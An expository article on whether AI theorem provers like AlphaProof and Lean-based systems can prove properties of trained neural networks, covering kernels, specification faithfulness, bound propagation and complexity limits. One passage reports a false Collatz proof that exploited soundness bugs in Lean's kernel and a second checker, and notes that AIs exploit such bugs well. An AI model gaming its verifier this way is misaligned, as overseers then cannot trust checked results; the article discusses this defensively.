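# Whether progress in AI theorem proving transfers to proving properties of neural networks

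## What a transfer from mathematics to neural networks would require

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find mathematical proofs. In recent years, AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof have found proofs of hard mathematical problems that a computer can check line by line. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than instructions written by a person, so an engineer can learn little about what it will do by reading its code. Some researchers expect the new provers to supply guarantees about neural networks, and the most ambitious hope for provably safe AI systems. Others doubt that anyone can prove much about a trained network.

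### Formal proof, Lean and its kernel

A formal proof is written in an artificial language, and each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, which makes it tedious to write and easy for a machine to check. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs, and most of the recent AI provers use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), over 750 contributors have formalized more than 270,000 theorems. Any of these theorems can serve as a lemma, an intermediate result that one person proves and others reuse.

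Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects finished proofs. The online guide *What is the kernel?* explains this design by the "de Bruijn criterion", which requires a proof search, however complicated, to produce an object in a small core language. A reader who trusts the kernel can then ignore any bugs in the search. An unreliable prover is therefore safe to use. If a language model proposes a thousand wrong proofs, the kernel rejects them and only computing time is lost. This design works only if checking takes little computation. If checking a proof took as much work as finding it, only the owner of the prover's hardware could confirm the result.

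Kernels have bugs too, and a strong prover may find them. On July 25, 2026, a repository appeared with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. According to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it. Three days later a user traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026), nanoda did not have this bug, but a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. De Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The developers fixed the bug quickly, and more independent checkers make such an exploit harder, so this looks like a manageable problem rather than a refutation of the method. Still, Lean's reference manual now classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly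 malicious code. For high-risk uses, it recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted file, building the proof in a sandbox and replaying it through more than one checker.

The kernel checks only whether a theorem has a valid proof. The same manual treats the meaning of the theorem's statement as a separate question, and adding more checkers does not help answer it.

### What a claim about a network looks like

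During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights. Once training ends the weights stay put, and the network is one particular function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) writes it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the list of constant weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, builds the function up layer by layer: multiply the input by a matrix of weights, add a vector, apply a simple function to each entry, and pass the result on. A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A trained network is therefore an explicit formula, though possibly one with billions of constants. (The formula uses exact real numbers while a computer rounds them, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems.)

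A claim about such a function has the general form "for every input x in a set X, property P holds of f(x; θ)". The specification is the exact formal statement of X and P. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a proof covers the whole set, while a test covers one input. The most studied example is local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small ε, and P holds if the network gives the image the photograph's label. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an older example, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its engineers required that it never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

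A toy example from Bollig's notes illustrates the form. Two networks each have two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. In the first, the nonzero weights are all 1 or −1, and a reader can work out that it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), which suggests that it may approximate the maximum. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for each combination the network reduces to a linear formula. Checking every combination can therefore settle a claim such as that, for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger input. This claim is false, because one ReLU switches off when x₂ is very small compared with x₁, and the error then grows to 0.853 at (10, 0). The weaker claim that the error never exceeds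 0.86 on these inputs is true, and its proof needs three cases.

For inputs drawn uniformly from the same square, however, the output is within 0.1 of the maximum about 96 percent of the time. This is an average-case claim, which concerns the share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, on which the network does well. Accuracy figures for AI systems are claims of this kind. They seldom need a proof, because random sampling estimates them with little effort and known statistical confidence. But sampling can miss a rare failure. Twenty random tests of the toy network would all be within 0.1 nearly half the time. A worst-case claim, which covers every input in X, matters most where failures are rare and harmful, or where an adversary chooses the input.

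If a network has finitely many possible inputs, one can prove either sort of claim by running the network on all of them. Jason Gross, who works on proofs about small transformers (the network design behind today's language models), explained in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, how much computation this takes. Each additional token, or unit of text, multiplies the computation by the size of the vocabulary, so it grows exponentially with the length of the input.

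A theorem about all networks of some type is ordinary mathematics, because the weights are variables and the definitions fit on a page. A prover that is good at mathematics should be good at proving such theorems. For example, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on every ReLU network, even after random noise has shifted the weights. A general theorem can also help with a particular network. Once a program has been proved to compute valid error bounds for any weights, it can be run on the weights at hand. Whether the resulting bound is tight enough to be useful still depends on θ, and that is where transfer is in doubt. Transfer here means that better theorem proving lets us prove true and useful claims about trained networks that we could not prove before.

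### Three conditions for a useful proof

A useful proof about a trained network requires that someone can state the property, that a proof of feasible length exists, and that a person or program finds it.

Stating the property is often the hard part. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. It is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need the network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the same difficulty for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Robustness avoids this problem by comparing the network's answer on one image with its answers on nearby ones, but it is a weaker claim, because a network can give the same wrong answer on all of them. The input set X is also hard to define. Engineers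 care about the inputs a network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases no precise definition of these exists, so specifications usually use small regions around the training examples instead.

Autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean's, helps with this condition only if a precise informal statement already exists. A program could translate "Never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is dead ahead and closing", which is nearly precise, but "recognises pedestrians" is too vague to translate. Even a good informal statement can be mistranslated, and no proof will reveal the error. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that verification tools establish that a program meets its specification but can barely assess whether the specification captures what its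 author intended. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, collected 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal versions to measure the problem. Their tool has one language model translate the formal version back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judge whether the two texts express the same guarantee. This is a sensible check, but it relies on a model's judgment and is therefore less reliable than a kernel's check of a proof.

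Bollig shows that for ReLU networks, any specification written with linear inequalities and quantifiers over real numbers is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle it. In principle, then, every such claim has a proof or a refutation, but it may be very long. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, so the toy network, with three ReLUs, has at most eight.

Cleverer proofs cannot always avoid this growth. One bad input is enough to refute a false claim about all inputs, but no similarly short evidence is known that works for every true claim. Recognising true claims is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then no proof system with efficient checking, including Lean's, has short proofs for all the true claims. *Complexity of Injectivity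 and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved this hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) found it even in networks four neurons wide whose only input is a number between 0 and 1, so the hardness does not require a large input space. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the question becomes undecidable when such a narrow network feeds its output back into itself with no limit on the number of rounds.

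The hard networks in these theorems are deliberately built from logical puzzles. Soltanalian, for instance, takes a formula made of m clauses and turns each clause into four ReLUs, so that the network's largest possible output equals one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true together. Anyone who can bound the output can then solve the puzzle. The noise does not remove this difficulty, because the gap in maximum output between solvable and unsolvable puzzles grows with m and becomes much larger than the noise's effect. Training does not produce networks in this way, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem makes no claim about typical trained networks. Whether those networks have short proofs of their useful properties is an open empirical question.

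Of these conditions, a better prover directly helps only with finding the proof. It can discover a short proof that people missed, or write out one that they had no time for. It cannot make the shortest possible proof shorter or decide what a safe answer is. It also need not work the way mathematical provers do. When Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues wrote *Vehicle*, the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers handled networks with up to millions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) likewise puts the practical limit at a few million. The two approaches can be combined. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses an untrusted solver to produce a certificate, a small piece of data that an exact checker can confirm, much as a proof assistant's kernel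 checks proofs found by other software.

Sceptics about transfer usually point to a difference between mathematics and networks. Three such differences recur, and each is a hypothesis for the cases to test. The first is that networks are large and have no evident structure. If that were the real obstacle, proofs should grow with the network even where its behaviour is simple. Gross gives a reason to doubt this: a network that generalises cannot be treating every input separately, so there should be shared processing for a proof to exploit. The second is that networks have no library of readable lemmas, like Lean's, for a prover to build on. Daggitt and colleagues take this view when they write that the modular reasoning at which proof assistants excel suits networks badly. A single network whose parts obey simple intermediate claims that shorten the proof would count against it. The third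 is that the properties people care about have no clean statement. The aircraft rule does have one, so the hypothesis can only be about how many important properties resemble that rule and how many resemble "recognises a dog".

### Labour or missing concepts

Even people who expect short proofs to exist disagree about why no one has found them. Some think researchers know roughly how such proofs would go, but writing them takes more expert hours than anyone can pay for. Others think no one has yet come up with the ideas that would make the proofs short.

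Software verification offers evidence for the labour view. The presentation from Lean describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the part of the Move programming language that controls access to memory, a safety-critical component. The 39,000 lines of work took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude repaired broken proofs, reused patterns and handled routine cases. Novel proof strategies still needed human insight, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days. The time saved is based on an estimate, and people had designed the program to have an intelligible structure, unlike the weights of a network.

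Gross's experience points more towards missing concepts. He told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning that one gets a short proof only by working out how the network does what it does. He also gave an example where current understanding falls short. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and a network may rely on this to keep its signals from interfering. Proving it for a given set of vectors requires comparing them pair by pair, which takes a lot of computation, and finding a faster method would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Gross proposes changing the network instead, so that its vectors follow a systematic pattern and a proof can bound their overlap with less computation. The projects he was advising at the time explore an easier case, whether retraining can suppress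 small noise that does nothing useful in the network. He reports no obstacle that looks fundamental to him, so he regards the concepts as missing only for now.

What automation can do depends on whether the bottleneck is labour or missing concepts. If it is labour, provers will reduce the work of proving things about networks much as they have for software, and more computing power will allow longer proofs about larger networks. If concepts are missing, a prover that only searches faster among known methods will mostly produce case analyses that grow exponentially, and progress will depend on someone, or perhaps a prover, finding an idea that greatly reduces the number of cases. The two situations are hard to tell apart. When experts have studied a tiny network for months and still have no short proof, they may lack a concept, or no short proof may exist.

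## AlphaProof and the Lean provers that followed

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs written in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a program tries many moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later set out the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

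### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had ever written in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million informal problems into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A summary of the paper from DAIR.AI reports that the translator succeeded on the first attempt 60 percent of the time. Errors hardly matter for training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. At the olympiad, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the contest problems by hand.

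A Lean proof consists largely of tactics, commands such as "use induction" that change what remains to be proved. *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, describes the system as treating proving as a game in which each tactic is a move and each position is a partial proof. The neural network suggests tactics, and a tree search follows the promising ones further.

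Some tactics split a goal into several. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, induction creates two goals, showing that the claim holds for 0 and showing that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The first is trivial, and the second follows because moving from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), which is even. The proof needs both, so AlphaProof values the split by its hardest remaining goal.

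When the search completes a proof, Lean checks it, and the result serves as the reward, so no person has to grade the proofs. Training on each verified proof makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that led to it, and the improved network can then solve harder problems. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way over several weeks.

For the hardest problems, the team ran the same loop again during the contest on variants of the target problem that the system generated. Hubert and colleagues reported millions of variants. In an interview that members of the Lean community (2024) discussed, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said a variant might be the same statement for even numbers only, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. AlphaProof learned from the variants it could solve until it could solve the original problem.

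At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

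### Provers since 2024

The usual test for later systems is PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, which people have stated in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in January 2026. Its table includes these results:

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
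| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on one H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average, $1,400 at most |

According to a note in *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported solving all 672 problems by the end of September. The developers report these scores themselves, but anyone with the proofs can check them in Lean. A perfect score does not demonstrate much originality, since the problems date from 1962 to 2023 and have published solutions.

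Small models have improved too. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters solved 89.8 percent of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, with 2,048 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, needed 8,192 attempts per problem to reach 88.9 percent. Open models of moderate size remained far behind the leaders on Putnam problems. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the best open model with about 32 billion parameters solved 110 of them.

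Several of these systems plan a proof before they write it. According to lecture slides from Harvard CS 2824, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses a general reasoning model to write an outline in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" wherever a step lacks a proof. A smaller specialised prover then fills the gaps one by one. One olympiad proof built this way is about 280 lines long.

Other systems reason in ordinary language and use Lean only at the end, or not at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an OpenAI model that scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad problems with no formal tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Grading is harder in research mathematics, where few people are competent to do it. When OpenAI tried ten specialised research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness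 was hard to establish without expert review.

Autoformalization has since made Lean practical for this purpose. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives mathematicians prompts for formalizing a paper of up to 150 pages with a commercial language model, provided the paper relies on nothing outside itself except Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The three had to design special workflows when they began in February and March 2026, but by November these were largely unnecessary. Larger projects have also succeeded. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions among the theorems that have been formalized.

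### The research results of 2026 and who checked them

In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems that an internal version of its model Astra had solved or substantially advanced. The tokens needed to find the results would have cost about $2,000, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz reported that the ten Lean proofs contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

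The Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, followed in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* says that an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The search used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

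On October 6 OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

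Fewer than half of these results have machine-checked proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42 percent of the main results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, reports that around 45 percent of the papers, or about 325, come with some Lean code. It adds that AI-generated code needs certain tests before anyone should rely on it, and that as of November 12 nobody had systematically run them on OpenAI's release.

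The other manuscripts are informal proofs that people still need to check. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without Lean proofs. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, but it has not endorsed the findings, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times).

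Later that month OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. If correct, the disproof would allow faster algorithms for such puzzles but would not by itself give short proofs about neural networks. Another is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has not published this proof and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of it first.

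The largest machine-checked result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and released on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions address the kind of kernel bug that let through the false Collatz disproof in July. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* adds that two comparison tools confirmed that the proved statement matches Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

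No person could read such a proof, but a day of checking by computer was enough to trust it. Proofs can therefore be much longer than anything a mathematician would write and still be feasible. This is of limited help for neural networks, because the number of on-off combinations of a network's ReLUs doubles with each added ReLU. A proof with only one line per combination would have about 17 million lines for 24 ReLUs.

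### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates how a translation can change a statement's meaning with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points.) In a faithful translation, for every continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

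Suppose the translator swaps two phrases, so that the formal version becomes "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivial, because x can be y itself. Lean correctly accepts the one-line proof, but the theorem doesn't establish that f has a maximum on K. Another version in the paper omits the word "nonempty" and is false, since an empty set contains no x. A prover will fail to prove it, and someone will probably notice. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, and a better prover makes them worse in one respect, because it quickly finds the easy proof and reports success. Similarly, if the formal description of a network's input set X contradicts itself, X is empty and every network satisfies the specification.

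Estimates of how often translation fails vary widely. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that Lean accepted 87.2 percent of its own agent's translated statements as well-formed, while 57.7 percent were both well-formed and judged to keep the original meaning. Across eight systems, the gap between these two shares ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The judge was a language model that agreed with human reviewers 91.5 percent of the time, but some of its rejections were mistaken. By human labels, 23.8 of the agent's 29.5 points came from real translation errors. For two models newer than the judge, a review classified only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors, so the newest systems probably translate better than their scores suggest. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* used harder material, graduate-level analysis, and found some change of meaning in 19 percent of formalizations.

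*FormalRx* (2026) lists 28 ways that translating a statement into formal language can go wrong. It also identifies a weakness in checking the formal version by translating it back into English, as Amster and Baker's claimcheck does. The second translation can hide an error in the first, so that the result looks like the original text. An error in a definition also affects every theorem that uses it, but *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier measurements left definitions out and used mostly easier mathematics. This is a reason for caution about neural networks, where many claims would need new definitions.

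Even when a statement is correct, its Lean proof can differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check did not support the original argument. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI's paper claims to control m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5 and uses a different argument.

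Hansen nevertheless thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Lean verifies that a network never gives a certain dangerous answer, that guarantee holds even if the accompanying explanation is wrong. A mismatch between the explanation and the Lean code does matter to people who hope to learn from the proof how the network works.

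### Do provers only recombine known ideas?

Gross and others suspect that missing concepts are holding back proofs about neural networks, so it matters whether provers can supply them. Scientific American plays down one of Astra's results, whose key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, attributing it to a superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, however, argues that models are moving beyond recombining existing ideas. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he cites as evidence more than ten new, publishable solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős.

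This is partly a dispute about words, since most human mathematics also combines earlier ideas. It is easier to test whether provers can use lemmas that people haven't already put in the library, and they can. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generates its own intermediate claims when it outlines a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its olympiad problem by adding a point to the diagram, which created pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so its 17 million lines had to include every further lemma needed to get from Mathlib to the Riemann Hypothesis.

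It is unknown how many of those lemmas express new ideas and how many restate published mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Alpöge says he is presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. But a prover that can build this much theory for one theorem might also build some for one network, so the lack of existing lemmas about networks is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The objection would be strong again if no simple claims were true of a network's parts.

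### What the provers relied on, and whether networks offer it

Mathematical statements are short. Mathlib states the Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines, which is why two tools and a group of volunteers could confirm within a day that Alpöge had proved the intended statement. The property in a claim about a network can be equally short, as the aircraft rule is, but the full statement also contains the weights. The number of weights makes the statement harder to prove, because a prover can't use a long list of decimals to find relevant theorems, as it can with the terms in a mathematical conjecture. It doesn't make the statement harder to trust, because a program can copy billions of weights without error.

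Mathlib is useful because its lemmas can be reused in many proofs. General facts about matrices, ReLUs and error bounds are equally reusable, and TorchLean, which a later section describes, is one attempt at a Lean library for networks. But a lemma about one network's weights, such as a claim that a certain group of neurons computes a maximum, is useful only for proofs about that network, and further training may make it false.

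The provers first learned from human proofs. Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the formal proofs in Mathlib, though few by machine learning standards, show the common techniques. Hardly any human proofs exist about how a trained network works, but this may matter less than it seems, because AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs it found itself. It needed many statements to prove, and a program can train any number of small networks and generate claims about each.

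Both fields also offer problems of graded difficulty. Mathematics runs from school exercises to open problems, and AlphaProof created intermediate steps by generating variants of problems. To make a claim about a network easier to prove, one can shrink the set of inputs, loosen the bound or train a smaller model. It is unclear whether proving these easier versions helps a prover with the hard ones. Solving an olympiad problem just for even numbers often reveals the main idea of the full solution. But on a small enough set of inputs, usually no ReLU switches, so the network is a single linear formula and the proof avoids the case analysis that makes the larger claim difficult.

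Once someone has written a specification, the exact reward carries over to proofs about networks, because Lean checks them by the same rules as proofs about prime numbers. Those rules don't measure whether a bound is useful, so a proof that the toy network's error stays below 1,000 is as valid as a proof that it stays below 0.86. But a bound is a number, so a developer can reward a prover for making it smaller. Nobody can write a specification for a property such as "recognises pedestrians", so there is no theorem to check and no reward.

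## How robustness verifiers prove things about networks

Researchers were proving properties of individual trained networks years before AI systems could write Lean proofs. They use programs called neural network verifiers, mostly to check local robustness.

### Local robustness

A neural network classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The score of label j on input x is f_j(x), and c is the label the network gives to a particular input x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j other than c and every input x whose entries each differ from the corresponding entry of x₀ by at most ε.

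Colour values in an image usually have 256 levels, which a network receives as numbers from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by one level, a change too small to see. But even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the claim covers up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, counting only whole levels, and a verifier has to prove the claim for all of them together.

The verifier looks for a violation, which is an input within the radius that gets a different label. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it shows that no violation exists, it has proved the claim. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, distinguishes complete methods, which settle every claim given enough time, from incomplete ones, which can handle larger networks but fail to prove some true claims. Marabou, a solver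 that grew out of a 2017 program called Reluplex, is complete. It treats the network and the negated claim as a set of constraints and checks whether any input satisfies them all.

### Bounds on a small network

Most of the fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs. To prove robustness, a verifier needs a positive lower bound on f_c(x) − f_j(x) for every label j other than c.

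The output of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range on the interval [0, 2] is [0, 1]. Interval bounds, the simplest kind, track the range of each quantity separately. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The difference is then at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, which gives [−1, 2]. These bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation treats the two terms as independent when both depend on the same x. The output could reach 2 only if x were 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

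Splitting the interval at x = 1 helps on the left half, where the second ReLU is off and the bounds are exactly [0, 1]. On the right half, ReLU(x) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so the bounds are still [0, 2]. Cutting the right half into smaller pieces tightens the bounds slowly. The upper bound on a piece of width w is 1 + w, so ten equal pieces are enough to prove that f never exceeds 1.1, but no finite number is enough to prove that it never exceeds 1. With d inputs instead of one, cutting each range into ten produces 10ᵈ boxes.

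Tracking the expressions themselves works better. On the right half, both ReLUs are on, so they equal x and x − 1, and their difference is exactly 1.

A method called CROWN extends this idea to ReLUs that may be on or off, by enclosing each one between two straight lines. On the whole of [0, 2], the first ReLU is always on and equals x. The second has an input z = x − 1 between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) lies between the lines αz and (z + 1)/2, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Replacing the second ReLU with the upper line gives f(x) ≥ x − x/2, which is at least 0. Replacing it with the lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than intervals, but a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 1, so CROWN finds the true range, [0, 1], without any splitting.

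*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds on this. Its α part uses gradient ascent to adjust numbers such as these slopes in whatever direction improves the bounds, much as training adjusts weights. The computation runs on graphics processors.

Even the best slopes do not always give the exact range. If x ranges over [−1, 2], the true range of f is still [0, 1], but both ReLUs can now be on or off, and the best slopes give only [−1/3, 4/3]. Splitting on whether the first ReLU is on recovers the exact range. If it is off, so is the second, and the output is 0. If it is on, x lies in [0, 2] and the earlier argument applies.

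Branch-and-bound repeats this step. The verifier computes bounds for a case, drops the case if the bounds prove the claim, and otherwise splits it in two. The β part of α,β-CROWN uses the conditions from each split when calculating the bounds. The finished proof is a tree of cases with a numerical bound at the end of every branch. A network with n ReLUs often needs far fewer than 2ⁿ cases because a branch can end while thousands of ReLUs are still undecided.

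### What the complexity results imply

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given specification. The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. One of the competition's test sets, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, consists of 100 networks that each encode a random 3-SAT formula. Each network has an input for each variable, and one output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. A second output is used to rule out input values strictly between 0 and 1. For one variable, this can be done with an expression such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

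Four competing tools nevertheless settled all 100 networks in under two minutes each. The theorem describes how the work grows across all possible puzzles, and random puzzles with at most 100 variables can be easy.

The results for transformers are worse. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a transformer that classifies texts of any length accepts at least one input. This holds even for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text. The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, and it is NP-complete when the work is measured relative to that length. It is also decidable if the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, but answering it can then take exponential time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*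 (2025) puts verification of the transformers it studies among the hardest problems that need exponential memory. The paper adds that its proof needs transformers that encode very large counters, so others may be easier to verify.

A language model in use has limits on both text length and precision, so undecidability is not the obstacle to verifying it. Sälzer and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes return no answer.

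These limits also apply to AI provers, but we can infer little from them about any one network. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals the f worked through above on [0, 2], and its interval bounds are exactly [0, 1] without any splitting or choice of slopes.

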